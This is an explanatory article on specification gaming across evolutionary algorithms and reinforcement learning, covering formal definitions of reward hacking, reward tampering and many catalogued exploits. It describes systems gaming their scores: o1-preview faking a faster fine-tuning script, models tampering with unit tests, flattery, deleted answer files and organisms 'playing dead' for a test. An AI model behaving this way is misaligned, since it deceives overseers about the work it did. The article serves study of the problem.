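# Specification gaming in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

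## How evolutionary search and reinforcement learning use a reward

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the objective a designer wrote down without doing what the designer wanted. It occurs wherever a computer searches for good behaviour by trying things and scoring them. Much of this search uses evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them and favour those with higher scores. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by making the actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers have used both to train simulated robots and game players, and more recently to fine-tune language models.

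In a well-known case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack led to no learning, since random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for progress, including one for grasping and lifting the brick. During the design work, the arm started flipping the brick over because the grasping reward used the "wrong reference point on the brick". The paper gives no further detail, but *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down.

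Krakovna and colleagues blame the brick-flipping on the reward, not the learning algorithm. That seems right, but the algorithm still matters. They point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss. A flaw in a reward function does no harm until a search finds behaviour that exploits it, and evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning search differently. Popov and colleagues ran only a gradient-based learner, so their experiment doesn't show whether an evolutionary algorithm with the same reward would also have flipped the brick. The wider questions are whether the two kinds of search game their objectives in the same ways, how to detect and count the gaming, and which choices of method, reward and scoring make it rarer or more common.

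### Policies, returns and fitness

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In the Lego task, the agent observes joint angles, joint velocities and brick positions, and each action sets the speeds of nine joints. The policy is a neural network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers, written together as θ) determine how the arm behaves.

An episode is one attempt at the task. For the arm, it lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. At each step the reward function produces a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many methods discount this sum, so that a reward counts for slightly less the later it arrives.

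Because rewards add up, a small reward earned over many steps can become a large total. In Popov and colleagues' published reward scheme, a grasped brick earns 0.25 and a finished stack earns 1.00. An arm that holds the brick in the air for 100 steps therefore collects 25 points without stacking anything. Popov and colleagues observed a version of this problem, in which some agents failed to stack because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

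Evolutionary search uses a fitness function instead of a reward function. The fitness function gives each candidate as a whole a single score, which is often the return. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved networks to play Atari video games, using the sum of the rewards in an episode, which is the final game score, as fitness. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can therefore maximise the same proxy reward (the score that stands in for what the designer wanted). When they do, any difference in gaming must come from how each method uses that score.

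### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies, evaluates and selects candidate solutions. Such and colleagues used one of the simplest versions, starting with a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million parameters.

1. Every network plays an episode and receives its fitness.
2. The highest-scoring networks, a fixed number of them, become parents. The others drop out.
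3. The algorithm picks a parent at random, copies it and adds random noise to all its parameters: child θ = parent θ + σε. Here ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each parameter, and σ sets how large the changes are.
4. Step 3 repeats until only one place in the new population remains. An unchanged copy of the best network fills it.

Scores in these games depend partly on luck, so Such and colleagues replayed the top ten networks for 30 more episodes each before choosing the best. Many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents. This one did not, but it was still competitive. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and one of the two reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison each got the best score on three, and the other reinforcement-learning method got the best score on four.

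In this design, how far a score exceeds the cutoff has almost no effect. Every network in the top group has the same chance of becoming a parent, and the highest-scoring one differs only in that it is also copied once, unchanged, into the next generation. An exploit that multiplies the score by a hundred therefore spreads no faster than one that just reaches the top group.

### Evolution strategies

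An evolution strategy also perturbs parameters and scores the results, but it combines the results into one new set of parameters instead of picking survivors as a genetic algorithm does. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simple version could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated walking. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar strategy to language models.

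Each round begins from the current parameters θ. The algorithm draws n noise vectors ε₁ to εₙ, makes n copies of the network, adds one noise vector (times σ) to each, and records the score of each copy. Then it normalises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the form that Qiu and colleagues use, the update is

new θ = θ + α × (1/n) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Zₙεₙ)

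where Z₁ is the normalised score of the first copy, and so on, and α is the learning rate. In words, the new parameters are the old parameters plus the learning rate times the average of the noise vectors, each weighted by its normalised score.

For example, a network might have one parameter and two copies, with noise of +0.5 for the first copy and −0.5 for the second, and scores of 3 and 1. The mean score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised scores are +1 and −1. The average of the noise weighted by these scores is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so the parameter increases by 0.5α. Both copies contribute equally to the increase, because a bad score in one direction is evidence for the opposite direction.

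Salimans and colleagues replaced each return with its rank in the population, which removes the influence of outliers. Qiu and colleagues left that step out for simplicity, so an unusually high score has more influence on the update in their version. A newly discovered exploit may well produce such a score, so two algorithms with the same name could respond to it quite differently.

The population can be small. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters with only 30 perturbed copies per round, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks used 10,000 or more.

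### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

A policy gradient method leaves the parameters alone during an episode and puts the randomness into the actions. The network gives a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws one. Afterwards the method works out an advantage for every action: how much better things went than one would expect from that situation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the gradient as the average, over all the steps in a batch, of

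∇ log π(a | s) × A

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave action a in situation s, A is the advantage, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is designed to allow several updates from the same batch of episodes. Reusing a batch saves time, but with the plain estimate it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO divides the new probability of each action by its old probability and clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the objective offers no further gain past those limits. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping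 and −0.39 without it. Clipping limits each update, but the policy can still drift a long way over thousands of updates, so clipping doesn't prevent it from learning an exploit that increases the reward gradually.

PPO normally estimates advantages by training a second network, the value function, to predict the return from each situation. For a language model, this network can be as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, the model wrote 64 answers to each mathematics question. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often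 needs far more samples per prompt than PPO because it estimates advantages only by comparing answers within the group.

GRPO uses the same normalisation as Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy, but it scores different answers from one model rather than different perturbed models.

### The KL penalty

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and training on an imperfect reward can spoil it. A common safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). To compute it, draw answers from the trained model, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the trained model than under the reference model, and average. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The training objective, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*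 (2025) has it, is then

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

and β sets the price of moving. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the solution as a tilt of the reference model towards high-reward answers. Precisely, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

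In this formula, the choice of β can determine whether the penalty suppresses a rare exploit or has almost no effect on it. Suppose that one answer exploits a flaw in the reward and scores one point more than every other answer, and that the reference model would write it once in a million tries. With β at 1, the best policy writes it about three times in a million. With β at 0.1, it writes it about 2% of the time, and with β at 0.05, more than 99% of the time. The formula rules out an exploit at every value of β only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero.

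The penalty also applies to exploits and honest improvements alike, in proportion to how unusual they are. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism. A reward model learns from samples of the initial policy, so it makes sense to keep the policy close to those samples, but doing so limits what the policy can learn. The paper notes that some recent projects have dropped the penalty where a fixed rule checks the answer, and warns that dropping it risks reward hacking (the usual name for gaming in reinforcement learning) where a trained reward model or another language model gives the score.

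Implementations apply the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, in different places. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), while GRPO adds it to the training loss. The evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues has no such penalty in its update, so anyone comparing it with GRPO has to check whether GRPO used the penalty and how strong it was.

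### Parameter noise, credit and survivors

Whether a search adds noise to actions or to parameters affects what kind of behaviour it tries. With action noise, the agent departs slightly from its usual behaviour at every step, while with parameter noise it follows one altered policy for the whole episode. Qiu and colleagues' perturbed models always pick the most probable next token, so every difference in score comes from the parameters. Salimans and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid trained with their evolution strategy learned to walk sideways or backwards in some runs. They never observed such gaits with TRPO, the policy gradient method that preceded PPO. They don't say how many runs produced these gaits, so the evidence is only suggestive. But if parameter noise reaches odd gaits that action noise misses, it could reach odd exploits too, and on other tasks action noise could find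 exploits that parameter noise misses. Parameter noise also smooths the score that the search optimises, which matters for claims that evolution strategies are harder to hack.

Evolution strategies and policy gradients also assign credit differently. An evolution strategy updates on the total reward for each episode, regardless of when the points came. A policy gradient with a value function can credit each action separately, according to what followed it. However, Salimans and colleagues argue that the variance (random error) of a simple policy gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for an evolution strategy doesn't depend on that number. Discounting reduces the variance but biases the estimate against effects that take a long time to appear.

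This contrast is weaker for language models than for robots. When *DeepSeekMath* rewards only the finished answer, GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. GRPO then assigns credit about as coarsely as an evolution strategy does, and the main remaining difference is where each method adds noise. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, which makes the credit finer again.

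The methods also differ in what they keep after each round. A genetic algorithm keeps many candidates, so a network that games the score and a network that does the intended task can coexist for a while if both are selected. PPO and GRPO keep one policy. An evolution strategy evaluates a population but also keeps only one policy, because it discards the perturbed copies once it has computed the update.

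### Where the two families overlap

Evolution strategies do not fit neatly among evolutionary methods. Such and colleagues classify them as gradient-based and reserve the label "gradient-free" for their genetic algorithm. An evolution strategy never computes a derivative of the network, but its weighted average of noise vectors estimates the direction in which the score rises. This is close to the method of finite differences, which changes a function's inputs slightly and measures how much the output changes. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) contains a short proof that the gap between the two estimates approaches zero as the population grows.

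Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, had already objected to simply equating the two. Traditional finite differences use tiny nudges to improve one setting of the parameters, whereas an evolution strategy improves the average score of a distribution of settings around it. This objection is compatible with the proof, because both methods in the proof use the same random nudges, large or small. Lehman and colleagues suggest viewing an evolution strategy as a policy gradient that acts on parameters instead of actions. A finding about evolution strategies does not automatically hold for genetic algorithms, which are also called "evolutionary" but select by rank and follow no gradient.

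The two methods can also be combined by running evolution as an outer loop around a gradient learner. A candidate may then be a set of training settings or a reward function. Gradient descent trains a policy under it, and the trained policy's score becomes the candidate's fitness. Qiu and colleagues mention related work that evolves prompts for language models or merges several trained models into one. A system with an outer loop can have two proxy rewards, one inside the training run and one outside it, and either can have a loophole.

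In LLM-driven program evolution, the candidates are computer programs. A large language model (LLM) edits them, and an evaluator, such as a test suite, a simulator or another model, scores each result. The LLM's edits replace the random noise used in older methods, and the LLM can read the program it is changing and sometimes the code that scores it.

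## What counts as gaming a specification

Comparing how two kinds of search game a reward requires a test for gaming that doesn't refer to either of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer one, which they present as the first formal definition. It compares the proxy reward with a true reward, which stands for what the designer wanted. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average return over many episodes. The two rewards are hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

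J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable on it. A switch that raises one reward and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count.

Take three policies for the brick-stacking arm, with invented scores:

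| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: nudges the brick | 1 | 1 |
| B: lifts the brick | 2 | 2 |
| C: flips the brick over | 3 | 0 |

The rewards are hackable over all three policies, because moving from B to C raises the proxy reward from 2 to 3 but cuts the true reward from 2 to 0. The same reward functions are unhackable over A and B alone, because B scores higher than A on both.

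### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2).

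Even the better proxy can fail when the robot acts randomly. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic on one day in ten averages 0.1 on the proxy and 1.1 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Practically every proxy reward can be hacked. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write as the true reward.

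The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and stick with the result. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. One such policy plays the best policy under both rewards with probability λ and the worst under both otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. If some other policy were 50% of the way up the proxy's range but 80% of the way up the true reward's range, the mixture with λ = 0.65 would have a higher proxy return and a lower true return, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Every policy must therefore be equally far up both ranges, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. The same result holds for policies that choose afresh at every step, though the proof is longer. It also holds when considering only policies that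 come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The impossibility result does not hold for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designer may have written a different one, like the reward for the attic alone. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy always picks the most probable token, so its policies are deterministic, but this alone does not protect it from a bad proxy.

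Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and even if no search would ever find those policies, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. By the theorem, all nine proxies were presumably hackable on the full set of policies, so the definition wouldn't have distinguished the five that were hacked from the other four.

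### The algorithm matters through the policies it reaches

The definition does not depend on the search algorithm. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path optimisation takes, and their opening examples include an evolved circuit. A genetic algorithm and PPO that maximise the same proxy can therefore differ only in whether they reach policy C, how soon they reach it, and whether they keep it.

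The emulator that researchers use to run Atari games contained a flaw that lay dormant in the same way. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a method that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the score counter rolls over at one million, and the emulator treated this as a reward of minus one million. An agent that earned 1.2 million points would have received about 200,000, less than an agent that earned 900,000. No earlier system had scored anywhere near high enough for this to matter. Go-Explore averaged about 1.7 million after its designers patched the emulator.

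The counter penalised good play instead of rewarding bad play, but the definition is symmetric, so it treats the two alike. Skalse and colleagues see this as its main weakness. A policy with a low proxy score and a high true score is rarely a danger, since a search that follows the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that future work should weight hackability by how likely an optimiser is to encounter the relevant policies. Such a measure would vary between algorithms, and any comparison of gaming in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning is in effect an attempt to estimate it.

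The definition also applies to evolution if expected fitness replaces expected return. The existing proof of the theorem, however, covers only fitness functions that sum the rewards for individual steps, as in the Atari experiments by Such et al. It doesn't cover, for example, a fitness function that records the greatest height a robot reached during an episode.

Skalse and colleagues also set no threshold for how bad the outcome has to be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets one by comparing the result with a base policy, such as typical human driving. Its test applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this test as less strict. For example, if policy C's true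 score in the table were 1.5 instead of 0, moving from B to C would still lose true reward, so Skalse and colleagues would call the rewards hackable. But if A were the base policy, the rewards would not be hackable under the *Correlated Proxies* test, because C would be better than A (assuming the proxy meets the correlation requirement). A designer who started from A might be content with C and never learn that B was possible.

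### Tampering with the reward

When the arm flips the brick, the reward function does exactly what its code specifies. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the reward function itself or with what it receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds:

- **Reward function tampering** is inappropriate influence on the reward function in use. The agent might rewrite its code, which many authors call wireheading, or manipulate the people whose feedback trains it.
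- **RF-input tampering** leaves the reward function (RF) alone and corrupts the information it receives about the world.

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, earning a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock. One variant, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also presents, adds a tile that changes the reward function's parameters. Stepping on that tile so that rocks also earn points would be reward function tampering, while making a rock register as a diamond would be RF-input tampering. A more realistic example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues label this example only partly real, since the bug exists but the agent is imaginary.

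They exclude ordinary gaming from tampering, whereas Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and doubt that it can be sharply distinguished from ordinary gaming. If the description of the environment includes the sensors and the memory that holds the reward, a reward function could in principle penalise interference with them. An agent that interfered anyway would then be exploiting a badly written reward function.

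Everitt and colleagues have a more practical criterion. A user assumes that certain conditions hold under which the reward function will match the intended one, such as nobody editing its code. Reward function tampering means making one of those conditions fail. Flipping the brick breaks no such condition, because the reward was wrong from the start. Skalse and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, causing a learned reward model to give it undeserved reward. The robot left the camera and the model untouched but corrupted the model's input. If the criterion is extended to inputs, this could be called tampering if the designer had been relying on a clear view, and gaming if the designer had never thought about the view.

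### Misgeneralisation, overfitting and welcome surprises

Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the policy learns an aim that coincided with the intended one during training. For example, if the blue brick always lies in the same spot while the arm is learning to stack the red brick on it, the arm may learn to put the red brick on that spot instead. If the blue brick is then moved, the arm will put the red one on the bare table. The reward function would correctly give no reward for this, whereas a gamed reward function gives high reward for the wrong behaviour.

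A system overfits when it scores well on the training cases but poorly on new cases of the same kind, under the same scoring rule. This can easily happen in Atari games without added randomness because, as Ecoffet and colleagues explain, an agent can get a high score by memorising a fixed sequence of actions. The usual remedy is "sticky actions", which disrupt a memorised sequence by giving the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice.

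One could also describe the memorised sequence as gaming, since it does well on the stated objective (the score in a predictable game) but fails the intended one (a policy that can cope with variation). A practical way to distinguish it from the arm's behaviour is to ask whether more varied test cases would expose the problem. They would expose the memorised sequence but not the arm, which could flip bricks in new positions and still collect the lifting reward each time.

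A welcome surprise is a solution that scores well on both the specified and the intended objective in a way nobody expected. The simulated humanoids that learned to walk backwards under Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy might qualify, if the designer only wanted them to cover ground. The gait is an exploit if the task also included facing forwards.

### The dispute over "reward hacking"

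Authors don't consistently distinguish these terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms of reward hacking or closely related concepts. Including goal misgeneralisation seems a mistake, because it can occur even when the reward function is correct and so needs a different remedy.

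Writers also disagree about whether reward hacking requires training on the reward that the system exploits. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post in an online forum, argues that the phrase covers two phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function rewards but the developers didn't want. The post's examples include the flipped brick and a language model that learns to flatter because a preference model scores flattery highly. Nobody can diagnose this from the behaviour alone, since it depends on which reward the training used. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described to it in words. For instance, the research organisation METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After some failed attempts, the model had the script copy the reference model and add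 random noise to the weights to simulate fine-tuning.

Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation often occur together, as when training rewards a model for tampering with its unit tests. But each can occur alone. A model can learn flattery from a flawed reward without cheating on any stated task. Conversely, the post cites experiments in which models learned task gaming from documents about reward hacking, or from training in which every outcome label was correct. It recommends reserving "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation because this fits the formal definitions better. It acknowledges that the distinction would be less clear for a model that worked out how training scored it and cared about that score for its own sake.

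The recommendation is sensible because a model may cheat at a task without having learned to do so from a flawed training reward, and the narrower usage avoids implying that cause when describing the behaviour. "Specification gaming" is more useful as the wide term, since both phenomena involve a high score on the stated objective and failure on the intended one. (The post uses the two terms interchangeably.) The dispute hardly arises for classic evolutionary search, because random mutation has no learned tendencies and any exploit that spreads does so because it scores well on the fitness function. When a language model writes the mutations, it could propose a cheat in the first generation, before the evaluator has selected anything. That exploit would score well on the evaluator without having been produced by selection.

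### Lost lives and broken simulators

In Montezuma's Revenge, too, it is hard to say whether anything went wrong. The player crosses rooms full of hazards with a limited number of lives, but losing a life doesn't reduce the score. A version of Go-Explore that trains a policy with PPO learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the missing penalty. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay (2016)* notes that the emulator supports such a penalty, but leaves it out. Its agents also kept running into monsters, but only because they had failed to learn to avoid them, so frequent deaths don't prove that an agent has learned to sacrifice lives.

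Giving up a life to save time is good play if the intended objective was a high game score, but gaming if it was to keep the character alive. A bug in the emulator, absent from the original game, stopped the agent from going on to the next level if it was on its last life. The agent often reached the treasure room in that state and got stuck. Sacrificing lives therefore also lowered its score, the stated objective, which looks more like short-sighted play than gaming. Ecoffet and colleagues responded by ending the episode at the first death. This stopped the sacrifices, but they justified the change by the bug, which is what they call unintended.

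Simulator bugs raise the same difficulty. Skalse and colleagues mention a cartwheel that Zhang and colleagues (2021) found for Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, which outscored earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator. A motion that works only because the physics fails is useless to someone building a robot, but an animator might want it, and an engineer checking the simulator for faults would want it even more. The same is true of the Super Mario bug and of a bug in the game Q*bert that an evolution strategy exploited for points. Neither the reward function nor the behaviour shows which of these purposes the designer had.

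### Who decides what was intended

The formal definitions assume a true reward that already ranks every policy. Designers rarely have one, and the post on the term "reward hacking" accordingly refers to a true reward only so far as one can be well defined. Go-Explore's designers, for example, could hardly have decided whether to allow a tactic that an agent later used, because they had thought it useless. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the same method, called losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge "a strict waste of time" because it sends the agent back to a place it has already seen, though the paper recognised that in another game, Pitfall, dying can carry the agent past hazards. Two years later, an agent was losing lives in Montezuma's Revenge partly to go back.

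One way to decide whether a behaviour is gaming is to ask what the designer would have said if shown it before training. This works for the flipped brick, because turning a brick over serves no purpose that anyone could have in asking for a stack. For the sacrificed lives there may be no answer, because the designer has to form a view on the spot, and seeing the result may influence that view. People can call the same behaviour creative or gaming depending on whether they like the outcome. With task gaming, it is also unclear whose intention counts, because the user who set the task may want something different from the developer who trained the model.

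Exploits are hard to count if researchers in one field tend to report odd solutions as ingenuity and those in another report them as failures. Their collections of anecdotes will differ even if the algorithms behave alike. Researchers can't choose the label afterward if they write down a hidden score (a measure of the intended objective that the search never sees) before the search begins. The score can't capture an objection that nobody has thought of yet, so some exploits will still surprise the person whose intention they violate.

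## Exploits that each kind of search has found

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures used to hear about exploits mostly in conversation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of them. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list that also covers reinforcement learning. An undated copy of it, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries.

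The cases can be compared by which part of the specification failed: the quantity that the score measures, the simulator or hardware in which the behaviour takes place, or the sensor or judge that reports on it. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have both produced exploits of all three.

### The quantity measured

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted creatures that could move over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which a fall converts into speed, and some creatures added a somersault that carried them further. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began, so that the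 energy in its starting posture no longer counted.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Many did jump, but evolution occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the next creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah only discovered why when he watched them. The trick worked because the new score measured the height of one block and not whether the whole creature had left the ground.

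The best-known case from reinforcement learning is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues classify this as badly designed reward shaping, the use of extra rewards for progress, as in the Lego task. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based".

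A potential-based reward starts from a function Φ that says how promising each situation is. For moving from situation s to situation s′, the agent receives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), these rewards add up to zero over any route that ends where it began, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The green blocks had no such balancing penalty, so each lap added to the boat's total. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an older case with the same flaw. In 1998 Randlov and Alstrom rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

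Both evolution and reinforcement learning have found ways to exploit falling over. Sims's evolutionary search could redesign the body, and so could a reinforcement learning agent on the list, which gave itself extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forwards. The boat's learner could only steer. For this exploit, control over the body seems to matter more than the algorithm.

### The simulator or hardware

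In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to it. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly while putting little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced almost perfect solutions at once, even for heavy bombers.

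He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. As the hook caught the cable, the evolved programs were creating forces that would have wrecked a real aircraft. The numbers were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no force, which implied no stress, and gave these programs a perfect score, ranking them above programs that braked gently.

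Evolutionary search can also exploit physical hardware. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which should generate its own repeating signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The output satisfied the fitness function but would presumably have stopped if someone had switched those computers off.

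Another evolved circuit is harder to classify. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip for 5,000 generations, until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on quirks of that particular chip. Lehman and colleagues classified it as a solution that exceeded expectations rather than an exploit, though an engineer who wanted a circuit to mass-produce would probably disagree.

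Reinforcement learning agents have exploited simulators in similar ways. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used PPO to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Agents moved by applying forces to themselves, and they could do so even while standing on a box and holding it, so seekers could ride a box to wherever a hider was. Hiders removed the ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects.

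Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have both found unintended ways past walls in video games. In NERO, which evolves robots while people play, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. In a Sonic game, PPO, a policy gradient method, increased its score by slipping through the walls of a level to get further to the right. The designers of both games had assumed that walls were solid, but the software didn't enforce this.

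### The sensor or judge

GenProg repairs programs by evolution. A user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order but not whether it still contained the numbers from the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

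In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the test gave every program in the population full marks. This is reward tampering, since the user had assumed that the answers would stay in place. It also shows that when a whole population shares one evaluator, a single candidate can disable selection for all of them. Search in which a language model writes the programs often relies on test suites too, and is exposed to the same risk.

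Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with a high mutation rate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which allowed the programs to evolve to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

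Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those of the normal environment, but this only slowed the rise in replication speed. The programs could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and they evolved to perform these tasks at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring replication in the normal environment and eliminating any program that outpaced its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues describe the programs as "playing dead", but the result doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the test deleted only the fast replicators it could detect.

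The same caution applies to the robot hand that moved between the camera and the ball it was supposed to grasp, since this behaviour didn't require any notion of an observer. In that 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model was trained on human judgements, and Krakovna and colleagues trace the error to those judgements. A flat image gives little sense of depth, so from that angle the hand appeared to be holding the ball. People approved of the pose, the reward model learned to reward it, and training made it more common.

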